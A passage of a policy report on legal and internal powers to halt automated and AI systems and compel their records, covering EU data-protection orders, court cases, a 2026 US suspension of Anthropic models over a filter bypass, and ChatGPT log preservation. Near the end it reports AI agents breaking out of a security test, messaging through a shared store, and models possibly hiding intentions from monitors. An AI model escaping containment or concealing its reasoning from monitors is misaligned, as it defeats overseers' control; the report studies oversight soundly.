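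This is probably the strongest power that any regulator holds over an EU benefits office in December 2026, because the main duties in the AI Act are not yet in force. To use it, the authority would need grounds in data protection law. It may have those grounds in the example, because the GDPR restricts decisions with serious effects that are made by a machine alone, and the office's system stops payments without review by a caseworker.

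Italy's authority, the Garante, has used the power against three chatbots:

- **Replika**, a companion chatbot. In February 2023 the Garante ordered its American developer, Luka, to stop processing Italian users' data, citing risks to children and the lack of age checks. It fined the company €5 million in 2025.
- **ChatGPT.** On 30 March 2023, ten days after a leak of users' data, the Garante imposed a temporary limitation on OpenAI. It objected that the company had not told people how it used their data, had no legal basis for collecting personal data to train its models, and did not check users' ages.
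- **DeepSeek**, a Chinese chatbot. The Garante acted on 30 January 2025, after the companies behind it replied that they did not operate in Italy and that EU law did not apply to them.

The Garante's president signed the first ChatGPT order alone, as an urgent measure for the authority's board to confirm afterwards. The order required OpenAI to stop processing Italian users' data, and OpenAI complied within about a day by blocking access from Italy. In April the Garante listed changes the company had to make, including clearer information for users, a way for them to object to the use of their data for training, and an age check. OpenAI made enough of these changes to restore the service on 28 April.

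DeepSeek did not accept the jurisdiction of Italy's data protection authority. Its app disappeared from Italian app stores, but in June 2025 Italy's competition authority opened a case about whether DeepSeek was properly warning Italian users about false answers, which suggests that they could still reach the service. An order to stop processing data works best against a company with staff, assets or customers in the country that it does not want to lose.

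Neither the GDPR nor the AI Act covers national security (Prabu and Wisniak, 2026, *When National Security Becomes a Shield for Evading AI Accountability*), so an intelligence service needs another overseer. In Denmark this is TET, an independent body. A new law extended TET's checks to the operations of PET, the police intelligence service, from January 2025 (TET, *Årsredegørelse 2024*).

In mid-2026 TET, which oversees the Danish intelligence agency PET, reported that one of PET's AI systems had been closed because of security problems. According to a Danish post quoted in PulseAugur's *Danish intelligence agency PET shuts down AI system over data leak risks*, the system had stored personal data that employees could retrieve by prompting it. Accounts differ on who closed it. The headline of Støyva (2026), *Tilsyn stengte KI-system hos dansk politis e-tjeneste*, says the overseer did, while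 HeadTopics' *AI-system nedlukket hos PET efter TET-kontrol*, an automated news summary, says PET closed it after TET's inspection. If PET closed it, the inspection was enough to stop the system without an order.

### Courts and consumer law

SyRI was a Dutch government system that combined data from different agencies to identify people at higher risk of committing benefit, tax or labour fraud. Civil rights organisations and two writers sued the state in March 2018. On 5 February 2020 the District Court of The Hague ruled that the legislation behind SyRI violated the right to private life in Article 8 of the European Convention on Human Rights, because it did not strike a fair balance between fighting fraud and protecting privacy.

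The state had not disclosed SyRI's risk model or indicators, so the court could not check the government's description of how the system worked. The court declared the relevant provisions non-binding because the legislation was too opaque and had too few safeguards. It did not need proof that SyRI had misjudged anyone. The government stopped using the system and did not appeal.

A ruling like this has a broader effect than an override because it removes the legal basis for every decision the system makes, but it takes a long time. If the benefits office's faulty update ran for as long as the SyRI case did, it would wrongly stop about 17,000 payments. Courts can issue an interim order much sooner, but a claimant asking for one would have to show urgency, probably with no records except a letter about one missing payment.

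Rite Aid, an American pharmacy chain, used facial recognition to spot suspected shoplifters from 2012 to 2020. In December 2023 the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) alleged that the system had produced thousands of false matches, which led staff to follow, search or publicly accuse innocent customers. The FTC relied on the general ban on unfair business practices in the FTC Act, which does not mention AI. Rite Aid disputed the allegations but agreed to an order that bars it from using facial recognition in its shops and online for five years. The company had already stopped using the system, so the order prevented a return to it but did not stop any ongoing harm.

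The order also required Rite Aid to delete, within 45 days, the photographs and videos it had collected and any models or algorithms derived from them. The FTC had developed this remedy in cases such as Everalbum, in which a photo app company had trained a face recognition model on its users' pictures without proper consent. Deleting only the pictures would have left the company with the model. Perez points out that in both cases the FTC had to rely on the company's sworn statement that it had deleted everything, because an outsider cannot easily confirm that nobody kept a copy. A deletion order can also destroy evidence, so anyone seeking compensation needs the records preserved first.

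### Export controls: the June 2026 directive

On 9 June 2026 Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 to the public. It was the same model as Claude Mythos 5, but with filters that sent requests about cybersecurity, biology and chemistry to a weaker model. Only a small group of cyber-defenders and infrastructure companies could use Mythos 5. On 12 June the US Department of Commerce ordered Anthropic to suspend access to both models for all foreign nationals, including Anthropic's foreign employees. Anthropic could not tell which users were foreign, so it withdrew both models from everyone.

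The company had 90 minutes to comply, according to a person close to it cited in The Irish Times' *Anthropic scrambles after Trump administration freezes its top AI models*. The government cited national security and pointed to a method of bypassing Fable's filters. Researchers at Amazon, an investor in Anthropic, had found the method and shared it with the company first. People close to the matter told the newspaper that agencies within the Commerce Department had tested Fable and approved its launch only days before the order.

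Anthropic objected that the bypass was narrow and already known, that other public models had comparable abilities, and that nobody had shown any harm. It accepted that the government should be able to block unsafe deployments, but through a legal process that was "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts". Perez notes that the directive is unpublished and its legal basis unstated, which makes the objection about process hard to dismiss even if the government judged the danger correctly.

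There was a serious argument for acting quickly, because a hearing that takes weeks may come too late if a model can break into classified systems in hours. Senator Mark Warner, vice-chair of the Senate Intelligence Committee, said on 11 June that the head of the National Security Agency (NSA) had told him that Mythos broke into almost all the classified systems the agency tested it on (IBTimes UK, *Anthropic's Mythos AI Cracked 'Almost All' US Classified Systems in Hours*). No agency had publicly confirmed this. *U.S. Export Controls on AI Models Escalate* (2026) cites a report in The Economist that describes the test as a major factor in the government's response.

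The NSA tested what the model could do when authorised testers used it, while the order followed a report about bypassing the filters on the public version. Together, the test and the report justify concern, because the filters kept the public from using the stronger abilities. They do not explain why the order applied to this model and not to comparable ones. Helen Toner of Georgetown University, a former member of OpenAI's board, told the newspaper that the government should expect models from OpenAI and Google to have similar abilities. She also thought export controls were badly suited to the purpose, because they kept the model from allied governments that needed it for cyber-defence.

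The government restored access in stages. Anthropic trained a classifier, a filter that recognises particular requests, to block the reported bypass, and Fable was available worldwide again on 1 July. This condition for restoring access was narrower than the one the FAA had set for the 737 MAX. The classifier addressed only the reported method, and security specialists widely agree that nobody can fully prevent such bypasses.

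### The case against broad halt powers

A halt can be wrong, and it can cause losses even when it is justified. After the Deepwater Horizon oil rig exploded in 2010, the US Department of the Interior ordered a six-month halt to deepwater drilling. A federal court blocked the order within weeks because the department had assumed that every rig was as dangerous as the one that failed. The department withdrew the order and issued another with the same effect, which an appeals court later held was not contempt of the first ruling. Winning in court brought the companies little relief. Rigs left the Gulf of Mexico in the meantime, and two drilling companies later went bankrupt.

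Stopping a system can also create a danger. In 2013, firefighters in Quebec shut down a burning locomotive on a parked oil train, following the railway's instructions. No other locomotive was running, so the air brakes slowly lost pressure. The train rolled downhill into the town of Lac-Mégantic and exploded, killing 47 people. A regulator that orders a benefits system to stop may likewise not know what depends on it, such as payments for claims it has already approved.

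Users bear much of the harm. According to Waymo data cited by Potter, the company's driverless cars have 82% fewer injury-causing crashes than human drivers. If that figure held on freeways, moving passengers into ordinary taxis could cause more injuries than the ban prevents. But Waymo produced the figure itself, and it covers all the company's driverless miles, while its freeway service had been running for only a year, with a long pause. The figure is also weak evidence of the risk to road workers in closed lanes, which was the reason for the ban. The June directive cut off access to the models for people who had nothing to do with the dispute. SITA's *Francúzska tajná služba ukončí spoluprácu s americkým AI gigantom Palantir* (2026) reports that four days later the French prime minister, announcing more money for French AI, said the country should not depend on partners able to cut off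 access.

The most serious allegation is that the administration used its power for political ends. Anthropic was already in conflict with the administration over AI regulation and over military and surveillance uses of its models, and was fighting the Pentagon in court. The administration said that the order had nothing to do with those disputes, but the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, publicly linked them, writing that events kept proving him right to have thrown the company out of his department. Japan Today reported criticism from both supporters and opponents of AI regulation, including the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, which said that the government should not make such decisions "impulsively" or out of "political favoritism". None of this proves that the motive was political, and without published reasoning, outsiders could not tell whether the directive came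 from a genuine safety concern or a grudge.

Those who accept the need for halt powers answer critics by proposing safeguards, the simplest of which is to require the government to state its reasons. California told the public which incidents led to the Waymo ban, but did so six days after the ban took effect. A company that knows the reasons can correct a mistake or repair the fault, and other companies can check their own systems for the same problem. Some evidence has to stay secret, particularly a working method of attack, but a government can withhold it and still name the legal basis and the kind of risk.

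Time limits on emergency orders are hard to get right. The US Clean Air Act lets the environmental regulator issue its own emergency order, lasting up to 60 days, when going to court first is not practicable. Under the GDPR's urgency procedure, an authority that acts before the lead authority can impose measures for up to three months. Such limits keep temporary measures from becoming permanent through neglect. But returning the 737 MAX to service on a fixed date would have been dangerous, since Boeing needed 20 months to meet the conditions. An expiry date protects both the company and the public better if the authority can renew the order by producing current evidence that the danger remains.

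Courts can review a halt before or after it takes effect. A US workplace safety inspector who finds an imminent danger cannot close the plant, because the Secretary of Labor must first ask a court for an order. This protects the employer but makes workers wait for protection. The FAA can ground aircraft first, and airlines may challenge the decision afterwards. That approach suits dangers that develop faster than a court can act, provided that the later review is quick and examines the evidence. The drilling case shows another weakness in court review, because an agency that loses can issue a similar order unless the ruling also covers any replacement order.

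The breadth of the order matters as much as any of these. A court faulted the drilling moratorium for treating all rigs alike, while California restricted only Waymo's freeway driving and let its other trips continue. The June directive covered only foreign nationals, but it became a worldwide halt because Anthropic had no way to separate them from other users. A partial halt is possible only if the system's operator has built the means to carry it out.

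## Who can compel the release of operating records

Cruise held the footage of its own accident, but California's regulator had leverage over the company because it could suspend Cruise's permit. A claimant, a newspaper or an equality body usually has no such leverage and needs a law that requires the company to hand over its records. These laws differ a great deal in how early someone can use them, and a company may delete its logs long before anyone has the right to read them.

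### Authorities under the EU AI Act

Article 12 of the EU AI Act requires high-risk systems to be able to log events automatically throughout their lifetime. Article 19 requires providers to keep the logs under their control for at least six months, and Article 26(6) requires the same of deployers. The EU has postponed these duties to December 2027 or later. Once they apply, a supplier that deletes its logs after 30 days, as in the example, will break the law unless another rule, most likely in data protection, sets a shorter period.

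Article 21, in Osborne Clarke's marked-up text, requires a provider to give a competent authority access to the logs under its control "upon a reasoned request". The authority must give its reasons but does not have to establish a breach first. For a bank, the authority is normally its financial supervisor. Deployers and claimants cannot use Article 21.

A separate power, in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 74*, gives market surveillance authorities full access to a high-risk system's documentation and to the data sets the provider used to train, validate and test it, remotely if necessary. These development records might show that the supplier tested its update badly, but not which payments the system stopped. An authority can see the source code only if it needs the code to assess whether the system meets the Act's requirements, and only after audits and tests based on the provider's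 data and documentation have failed to settle the matter. Testing before reading the code suits the example, since re-running the stopped claims through the old and new versions would reveal the fault faster.

For now, authorities can check only the parts of the Act already in force. They rely mainly on the EU's general product surveillance regulation, which lets them demand documents and data, inspect premises without notice and reverse-engineer samples.

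Article 77 originally let bodies that protect fundamental rights, such as equality bodies, ask providers and deployers directly for any documentation that the Act requires. Since the 2026 amendment, they have had to ask the market surveillance authority, which must supply the material without undue delay and obtain it from the provider or deployer where necessary. If the documents don't show whether someone's rights were infringed, the body can ask the authority to organise a test of the system. According to *The 47 recitals of the Digital Omnibus on AI*, the amendment leaves intact any power these bodies have under other laws to question companies directly. The change therefore mainly affects bodies without strong national powers, which now depend on how diligently the market surveillance authority pursues their requests.

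The AI Office supervises systems whose provider also built the underlying general-purpose model, and it can ask companies for information before it opens an investigation. A company may decline a simple request but risks a fine if it answers falsely. If the AI Office issues a formal decision, refusing to answer is also punishable. A national authority that cannot finish its investigation because it lacks information about a general-purpose model can ask the AI Office to enforce access. The AI Office then has 30 days to supply the information it considers relevant.

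The Act lists the AI Office's power to make companies retain data and documents as an addition to the ordinary powers of a market surveillance authority, which suggests that national authorities have no such express power. In the example, a national authority could not simply tell the supplier to stop deleting the logs, so it would have to start obtaining them before day 31.

Authorities that obtain records must keep them confidential. Article 78 requires them to request only strictly necessary records and to delete those they no longer need. The authority's copy may therefore no longer exist when a claimant wants to use it in a later lawsuit.

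### Data protection authorities and other regulators

The GDPR gives data protection authorities a broader power that already applies. Under Article 58(1), an authority can order a controller (the organisation that decides why and how to use personal data) and a processor (one that handles the data on the controller's behalf) to provide any information it needs for its tasks. In the example, the office is the controller and the supplier would normally be its processor. The authority could demand the claimants' logs directly from the supplier, regardless of the contract and whether or not the software counts as AI. A company that refuses access risks the same fine as one that defies a ban on processing.

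A claimant can complain to the authority but cannot make it demand the logs by a particular date. If the authority ignores the complaint, the claimant can go to court after three months. By then the supplier would have deleted every log from the first 20 days.

The European Commission addressed that problem in January 2026, after images of unclothed women and children made with the chatbot Grok spread on X. It ordered X to keep all internal documents and data about Grok until the end of the year. The Decoder's *EU orders X to preserve all Grok-related documents through 2026* reports that this extended an earlier order about X's algorithms and illegal content, and that the Commission had not yet opened a new formal investigation. It opened one later that month. The order made X keep the records before the Commission had decided what to do with them, but did not itself give anyone the right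 to read them.

The Commission's power comes from the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms. The power covers only the largest platforms and search engines, so it does not apply to the supplier of a benefits system.

In the United States, the Federal Trade Commission can order companies to file special reports even if it suspects no violation. It used this power in September 2025 to question seven companies about their companion chatbots. When it does suspect a violation, it can issue a civil investigative demand, which works much like a subpoena (a legally binding demand for documents or testimony). If the company refuses, the FTC has to ask a court to enforce the demand.

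### American lawsuits and the ChatGPT logs

Someone who sues in an American federal court can use discovery, in which each side must give the other relevant material. The burden of producing the material must be proportionate to the needs of the case. Discovery normally starts only after the parties have met to plan it, and defendants often ask to postpone it until the judge has decided whether the case can go ahead. A claimant suing the benefits office could also subpoena the supplier, which is not a party to the case.

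The duty to preserve evidence begins earlier, when an organisation can reasonably expect a lawsuit. A letter from a claimant's lawyer on day 21 might be enough to create it. But under Rule 37(e) of the federal rules, a court can impose the most serious penalties for lost electronic evidence only if the party meant to deprive the other side of it. One such penalty is telling the jury to assume that the evidence was unfavourable. A supplier that carelessly let its routine deletion continue might therefore face little penalty. A court order makes clear what the supplier must keep.

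The New York Times obtained such an order against OpenAI, but it took a long time. The newspaper sued OpenAI and Microsoft in December 2023 for using its articles to build their AI systems, and other news organisations joined later. They wanted ChatGPT's output logs, which could show how the chatbot used their work. In January 2025 they complained that OpenAI was deleting some of these logs. Magistrate Judge Ona Wang refused to order OpenAI to keep all of them, but asked whether it could separate or anonymise the conversations that users had asked it to delete. OpenAI cited its users' wishes and privacy laws around the world.

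By May the company had still not told the court whether it would take such steps without an order. On 13 May, Wang (2025), in *In re OpenAI, Inc., Copyright Infringement Litigation*, directed it to preserve and segregate all output logs that it would otherwise delete, including those that users or privacy laws required it to delete. The order applied only to future deletions and came 111 days after the January hearing, by which time the supplier in the example would have erased every log of the faulty update.

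OpenAI asked the district judge, Sidney Stein, to reconsider. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Fails To Pare Back Order To Preserve User Data* (2025) reports that he refused on 26 June, calling it a "permissible inference" that some users would want to delete chats because they may have been using ChatGPT to infringe copyright.

OpenAI's general duty to keep new logs ended on 26 September 2025 by agreement between the parties. The U.S. District Court for the Southern District of New York's *Stipulation and Order to Terminate OpenAI’s Ongoing Obligations Under the Preservation Order* (2025) still requires OpenAI to keep the logs it had already set aside, except those of requests from the European Economic Area, Switzerland and the United Kingdom. OpenAI must also preserve future logs from accounts linked to about 90 websites that the news organisations named, wherever the users are. An update to OpenAI's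 *How we’re responding to The New York Times’ data demands* (2025) dates the stored data to April through September 2025.

A party that has secured the logs still has to persuade the court to let it read them. According to OpenAI's *Reporting the facts about the New York Times’ lawsuit*, the Times demanded 1.4 billion conversations in May 2025. *OpenAI Loses Privacy Gambit* (Lee, 2026) describes a request for 120 million. OpenAI offered 20 million, and the news organisations accepted. In October OpenAI proposed instead to run keyword searches and hand over only the conversations that involved the plaintiffs' works. Wang rejected the proposal in November, and Stein upheld her decision on 5 January 2026.

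OpenAI's main objection was privacy. In its appeal, the company argued that the order would cause "one of the largest transfers of private personal information ever" by a federal trial court, although no one had shown that most of the conversations were relevant (OpenAI, 2025). Stein accepted that users had sincere privacy interests but found that three safeguards protected them. The sample was small compared with the tens of billions of logs OpenAI held, the company would remove identifying details, and a protective order already limited what the plaintiffs could do with the material. Conversations that did not reproduce news articles were still relevant because they could show whether ChatGPT's answers compete with the plaintiffs' journalism, which matters to OpenAI's fair use defence.

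Stein also rejected a comparison with a wiretap case, since ChatGPT's users had given their words to OpenAI voluntarily. According to National Law Review, he found no authority requiring Wang to choose the least burdensome way of producing the logs. But he was only reviewing her rulings, which he found "neither clearly erroneous nor contrary to law", according to ABA Journal's *ChatGPT creator must turn over 20M chat logs in copyright litigation*. Another judge could reasonably order a narrower search, and a higher court might set a different rule.

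Part of this reasoning would not transfer to a benefits office. Claimants have to provide details of their income and health to get paid, whereas people choose to use a chatbot. But the claimants whose payments stopped have an interest in disclosure that most ChatGPT users lacked. The logs would also cover about 20,000 decisions over the 20 days instead of 20 million conversations. A court could let an expert examine them with the names removed, and the office could then match the faulty decisions to the claimants.

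OpenAI complied with the order and restricted copying and printing of the conversations. In March 2026 Wang ordered it to produce 88 million more logs, from before it introduced a filter to block the reproduction of protected books and articles (Bloomberg Law's *New York Times Wins Bid for OpenAI President’s Diary in IP Suit* (2026)). Logs made after the filter would not show how ChatGPT behaved without it. The benefits office would need logs from before its faulty update for a similar reason.

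In July the news organisations asked the court to penalise OpenAI. *OpenAI faces sanctions bid* (Los Angeles Times, 2026) reports their allegations that the company spent two years misrepresenting its ability to search its training data and logs, and that an employee's recent testimony contradicted its earlier statements. OpenAI called the allegations "blatantly false". *OpenAI Fights Sanctions Bid In News Copyright MDL* (Moreno, August 2026) reports that the company denied violating the preservation order and opposed a penalty that could bar it from relying on the 20 million conversations. A party that asks for records usually has to rely on the holder's description of what exists and what a search can find, at least until someone testifies under oath.

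### Suing over a decision

People harmed by a decision system often have to sue before they see its records. In November 2023 the estates of two American patients sued the insurer UnitedHealth over nH Predict, software that estimates how long a patient will need care after leaving hospital. They alleged that the company used these estimates to end payment for nursing care against doctors' advice, and that it reversed about 90% of the denials patients appealed. UnitedHealth replied that the tool did not make coverage decisions.

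In February 2025 the court dismissed most of the claims because federal law on Medicare (the public health insurance for older Americans) overrode them. It let the claims for breach of contract and bad faith continue, since the insurer's own documents had promised that clinical staff or doctors would make the decisions. Operating records could help show whether they did. In September 2025, nearly two years after the lawsuit began, the court refused UnitedHealth's request to split discovery into phases. The AI Act's minimum period for keeping logs is only six months. People prosecuted on computer evidence can be worse off still, as were the British sub-postmasters who never received the Post Office's audit data.

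The EU's new Product Liability Directive, which member states must write into national law, covers products, including software, that reach the market or enter service after 9 December 2026. If a person who sues presents enough facts and evidence to make the claim plausible, the court can order the defendant to disclose relevant evidence at its disposal. If the defendant fails to do so, the court presumes that the product was defective unless the defendant proves otherwise. Withholding the records may therefore be riskier for the company than releasing them.

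The Directive would not help most claimants in the example. It compensates for death, injury (including medically recognised psychological harm), damage to property and loss of data, but not for purely financial loss such as a missed benefit payment. Someone who became ill because the money stopped might have a claim, though proving the connection could be hard. The claim would be against the supplier as manufacturer, not the office that used the system. The Directive sets no period for keeping logs, so a supplier that had deleted them could argue that they were no longer at its disposal.

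### The person whose data it is

Under Article 15 of the GDPR, anyone can ask an organisation for a copy of the personal data it holds about them, without giving a reason or going to court. If a machine alone made a decision with serious effects, the person can also ask for meaningful information about the logic involved. A claimant in the example could therefore request the data behind the stopped payment and an explanation of why the system stopped it. The office has to answer even if the data is on its supplier's servers. Each claimant gets only their own records, so revealing the pattern would take many requests.

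The office has a month to answer, or three months if the request is complex. If a claimant asked on day 21, the office could reply on time on about day 51, after the supplier had deleted all the logs of the fault. In guidelines, the EU's data protection regulators tell organisations with short retention periods to make sure data does not disappear while they deal with a request. Claimants can also use Article 18 to make an organisation keep data that it no longer needs but that they need for a legal claim. This works somewhat like a preservation order for one person's records and does not require a judge, but the claimant has to know about it and ask in time.

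Uber drivers have used these rights in the Netherlands. Several sued in 2020 after the company deactivated their accounts on suspicion of fraud. In April 2023, about three years after the drivers' requests, the Amsterdam Court of Appeal ordered Uber to explain the automated decisions about some of them, and rejected its argument that trade secrets prevented this. A lower court later imposed a penalty of €584,000 because Uber had not fully complied.

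Once the rules for high-risk systems apply, the AI Act will entitle people to have the deployer explain the system's role in certain decisions about them, but this right does not cover the underlying records. The United States has no general right of access like the GDPR's, but it has narrower ones. For example, a person appealing a decision about Medicaid, the health insurance programme for people on low incomes, can examine their case file before the hearing.

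### The public

Freedom-of-information laws let anyone request records from a public body without showing a personal interest. US federal agencies and British public authorities generally have 20 working days to respond, but many take longer. The request goes to the public body, so it may fail if only the supplier has the records. British law also covers information that someone else holds on the authority's behalf, which could include the supplier's logs, depending on the terms under which it keeps them. In Britain, it is a crime to destroy requested information to prevent its release.

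For *Algorithmic Transparency for the Smart City* (2018), the law professors Robert Brauneis and Ellen Goodman filed 42 open records requests in 23 US states about six predictive programs, used in fields such as policing, bail and child protection. Almost none of the replies let them judge what the programs did or how well they worked. Only Allegheny County in Pennsylvania supplied both its algorithm, including the factors and their weights, and substantial detail about how its developers had built it. Agencies and their suppliers made overly broad claims of trade secrecy, but Brauneis and Goodman found that missing records were a bigger obstacle. Many agencies had never produced documents about what their program was for and how they had checked it, or had never obtained them from the supplier.

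For an investigation published in 2023, Lighthouse Reports and the magazine Wired contacted cities across Europe about systems that scored welfare recipients for fraud risk. Only Rotterdam was willing to share its code. It also released the model itself when faced with possible court action under the Dutch information law. The reporters could then change one characteristic of an invented claimant at a time, such as sex or fluency in Dutch, and see how this affected the score. The city had stopped using the model in 2021, so the disclosure came too late to prevent any decisions, but it helped people understand past ones.

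Partial disclosure is also common. In 2024 Britain's Department for Work and Pensions responded to a request from the Public Law Project, a legal charity, by releasing a fairness analysis of software that selects benefit claims for fraud checks. The department released the analysis's finding of disparities between groups but withheld details that it said could help fraudsters.

A requester in the benefits example would do better to ask for a table of how many payments the system stopped each day than for the system's code. The table would contain no names and probably no trade secrets. It would show a rise from day 1 if the usual number of stops did not vary too much.

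### Legislators

A member of Congress can write to a company at any time to ask for its logs, but the company can refuse. A letter can still get results, particularly from a company that wants to influence legislation or avoid a public hearing. When a committee requests records, as in Congress's request for OpenAI's logs, anyone who destroys them also risks prosecution, because corruptly obstructing a committee's inquiry is a federal crime. A letter from one member acting alone does not start such an inquiry.

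A congressional committee needs a subpoena to compel a company to release records, and its inquiry must serve a legitimate legislative purpose. Many House committee chairs can issue a subpoena alone, while Senate committees usually need a vote or the consent of the senior member of the other party. Legislators in the minority therefore generally have to rely on letters. If a company defies a subpoena, the full chamber can vote to hold it in contempt and refer the case to the Justice Department, which may decline to prosecute. Enforcing the subpoena in court instead can take months or years.

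A legislature can obtain company documents that a foreign court has sealed, but this depends on someone who has them being within the country. In November 2018 a British parliamentary committee wanted internal Facebook documents that a Californian court had sealed. The founder of an American software company that was suing Facebook happened to be in London with copies, and Parliament's serjeant at arms compelled him to hand them over. The committee published them the following month.

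### Trade secrets

Companies object to disclosure at almost every stage, citing trade secrecy. The concern is real, since a rival with enough of a system's inputs and outputs could train a model to imitate it, and someone who knows a fraud check's exact thresholds could avoid it. But the concern is weaker for operating records than for source code. A competitor would learn very little from the date and version of the supplier's update or the list of claims it stopped.

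Courts and regulators can also protect a secret without withholding it from everyone. The ChatGPT logs went to the plaintiffs under a protective order, and Article 78 of the AI Act requires authorities to keep the information they obtain confidential. The Court of Justice of the European Union ruled similarly in February 2025, after a mobile phone company refused an Austrian woman a contract costing about €10 a month because of an automated credit score. The court held that she was entitled to an explanation she could understand of how the system had used her data, and that a formula alone would not be enough. If the scoring company believed that this would reveal trade secrets, it could not decide for itself to withhold the information. It had to give it to the data protection authority or the court, which would weigh the interests of both sides.

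Houston's school district judged its teachers using scores from a private company's secret software, and the teachers' union sued because nobody could check the scores. In 2017 a Texas judge let the constitutional claim proceed to trial. He reasoned that if a public body bases important decisions on algorithms too secret for a fair process, the remedy is to overturn the policy while leaving the algorithms secret. The case settled before trial, so this was not a final ruling. But his reasoning gives public bodies a good reason to secure access before they buy a system, because they could lose the right to use it if the supplier refuses to release the records.

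### The routes compared

| Seeker | Legal basis | Earliest moment of use | Main ground of refusal |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU national authority | AI Act, Arts. 21 and 74 | For logs of high-risk systems, December 2027 or August 2028 | The provider does not control the logs |
| Fundamental rights body | AI Act, Art. 77 | Once the rules for high-risk systems apply, through the national authority | The body does not need the documents for its mandate |
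| AI Office | AI Act, Art. 75a | Before it opens an investigation | The system is outside its competence |
| Data protection authority | GDPR, Art. 58(1) | At any time, without a complaint | The authority does not need the information for its tasks |
| European Commission | Digital Services Act | Before a formal investigation | The platform is not one of the largest |
| Party to a US lawsuit | Federal discovery rules | After suing, though the duty to preserve starts when a lawsuit is foreseeable | Relevance, burden or privacy |
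| Injured person in the EU | Product Liability Directive | In court, with a plausible claim about a product released after 9 December 2026 | The harm is purely financial |
| Person whose data it is | GDPR, Arts. 15 and 18 | At any time, with a reply normally due in a month | Trade secrets or other people's privacy |
| Journalist or member of the public | Freedom-of-information law | At any time | The public body does not hold the records, or they are confidential |
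| Individual legislator | None, only a letter | At any time | The company can simply decline |
| Congressional committee | Subpoena | Once the chair or committee authorises it | No legitimate legislative purpose |

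## Giving someone inside the organisation the authority and means to stop

Most of the powers described so far belong to someone outside the organisation, and several will not apply until December 2027 or later. In the meantime an organisation can create its own stop authority, by a written decision of whoever runs it. The work has seven steps:

1. name the person who may order a suspension, and a deputy for every hour the system runs;
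2. write the trigger;
3. protect anyone who stops the system in good faith;
4. find the points where a stop takes effect;
5. prepare the fallback;
6. set the conditions for restarting;
7. rehearse.

The first three steps require little more than a signature, but at the fourth the organisation often finds that it cannot carry out the stop it has just authorised.

### Who may stop the system

In the benefits office, caseworkers see the wrongly stopped payments, but only a manager could order a suspension. Oil refinery workers can face the same problem. According to Perez, American federal law assigns the emergency shutdown of a process plant to "qualified operators", while other employees may only refuse work that they reasonably believe would kill or seriously injure them. After a fire at Chevron's Richmond refinery in 2012, California began requiring refinery employers to let any employee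 recommend a shutdown because of a safety hazard, and to let the operator in charge of the unit order one.

The office could copy this arrangement. Any caseworker could call for a suspension, and a duty manager would have to accept or refuse within an hour and write down why. Caseworkers could then tell what they know to someone who has to respond.

The duty manager should know the work but shouldn't have targets that depend on the system running. If the office cannot find such a person, it can give two people the authority to stop the system independently and require both to agree before it restarts.

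Deputies matter because the system runs every day. If a caseworker raises the alarm on Friday evening and nobody with the authority to suspend it is available until Monday morning, the system will wrongly stop another 50 payments.

Staffing the role costs money, and public bodies are short of it. *Keeping a human in the AI loop is 'untenable' due to cuts* (Will, 2026) reports that assessment from an IT official at the US Department of Agriculture. But a human in the loop usually checks the system's individual outputs, so the cost grows with the number of decisions. A duty manager with the authority to stop the system costs about the same whether it decides 1,000 claims a day or 100,000. That makes the role affordable for an office that can't check every decision, although somebody still has to notice when something is wrong.

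### What should trigger a stop

Staff are likely to miss a fault when each of them sees only a few of its effects. If the office has 50 caseworkers, 25 wrong stops a day means each sees one every two days and might take it for an ordinary mistake. Perez describes the same problem with AI agents, which carry out multi-step tasks using other software. An agent can drift outside its task through a series of reasonable-looking steps, none of which would justify a halt by itself. A useful trigger is therefore based on totals for the whole office. It could be ten confirmed wrongful stops in a day, or a daily total of stopped payments well above the normal range, which software can check automatically.

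The main choice is whether to keep a suspect system running until someone shows that it is faulty, or stop it until someone shows that it is safe. Most organisations keep it running without ever having decided to, so the caseworker who suspects a fault has to prove it.

OpenAI chose the opposite rule for its most serious alerts after its agents broke out of a security test in July 2026. Automated monitors read its models' written reasoning and their actions as they work, and page staff at any hour if they detect something severe, such as a breach of a critical security boundary. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the company expects responders to pause the activity, even without proof that the danger is real, if they cannot establish within 30 minutes of the page that the alert is false.

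The 30 minutes are only part of the delay, because OpenAI's technical report sets a separate goal of notifying staff within 30 minutes after the monitors detect a concern. A pause could therefore come an hour after detection. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) describes the same two periods and adds that a model's written reasoning does not always accurately reflect its motives. A model that hid its intentions might never set off the alert.

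OpenAI is also building a way to end an evaluation automatically if nobody responds when paged. When The Next Web's *OpenAI tells House Democrats it is building automated shutdown capability* (2026) appeared on 2 September, people still had to pause evaluations themselves. Perez describes a similar design, common in chemical plants, in which a loss of power or signal moves the plant into its safe state.

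An episode before the July break-in suggests why the default matters. On 27 June a security tool alerted OpenAI to suspicious network activity. Responders traced it to an evaluation whose agents were exchanging messages through a shared software store. The on-call staff knew by then that the alert was genuine, but advised that the run did not need to stop. Under the new rule, a genuine alert would have been a reason to pause if the company had ranked it among the most severe.

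OpenAI calculates that its current monitors would have paged the security team more than a day before the agents broke into Hugging Face. However, OpenAI improved these monitors using what it learned from the incident, so they would probably do less well against a new kind of misbehaviour.

### How sure to be before stopping

The right default depends on how much harm a halt does. Suppose that without the system, the benefits office's staff can decide only 400 of the day's 1,000 claims, so 600 have to wait. Suppose also that the office considers one wrongly stopped payment as bad as 100 claims each waiting a day. If there is a fault, running the system for another day wrongly stops 25 payments, which is as bad as 2,500 one-day delays. If there is no fault, running it does no harm. Stopping the system causes 600 one-day delays in either case.

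Running is therefore worse than stopping when the probability of a fault exceeds 600/2,500, or 24%. If the office can restore an earlier version of the software and only 50 claims have to wait, the threshold falls to 50/2,500, or 2%.

The figure of 100 is a value judgement, and the answer is sensitive to it:

| One wrongly stopped payment is as bad as | Stop above this probability, with manual processing only | Stop above this probability, with an earlier version |
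|---|---|---|
| 24 one-day delays | 100% | 8% |
| 50 one-day delays | 48% | 4% |
| 100 one-day delays | 24% | 2% |
| 500 one-day delays | 5% | 0.4% |

If an office's only fallback is manual processing, and it considers one wrongly stopped payment less harmful than 24 delayed ones, it should keep running the system even when it is certain the system is faulty. Most claimants who have lost their rent money would put the figure much higher. That is a reason for the office to set and publish the figure in advance, so that the duty manager doesn't have to invent one on the spot.

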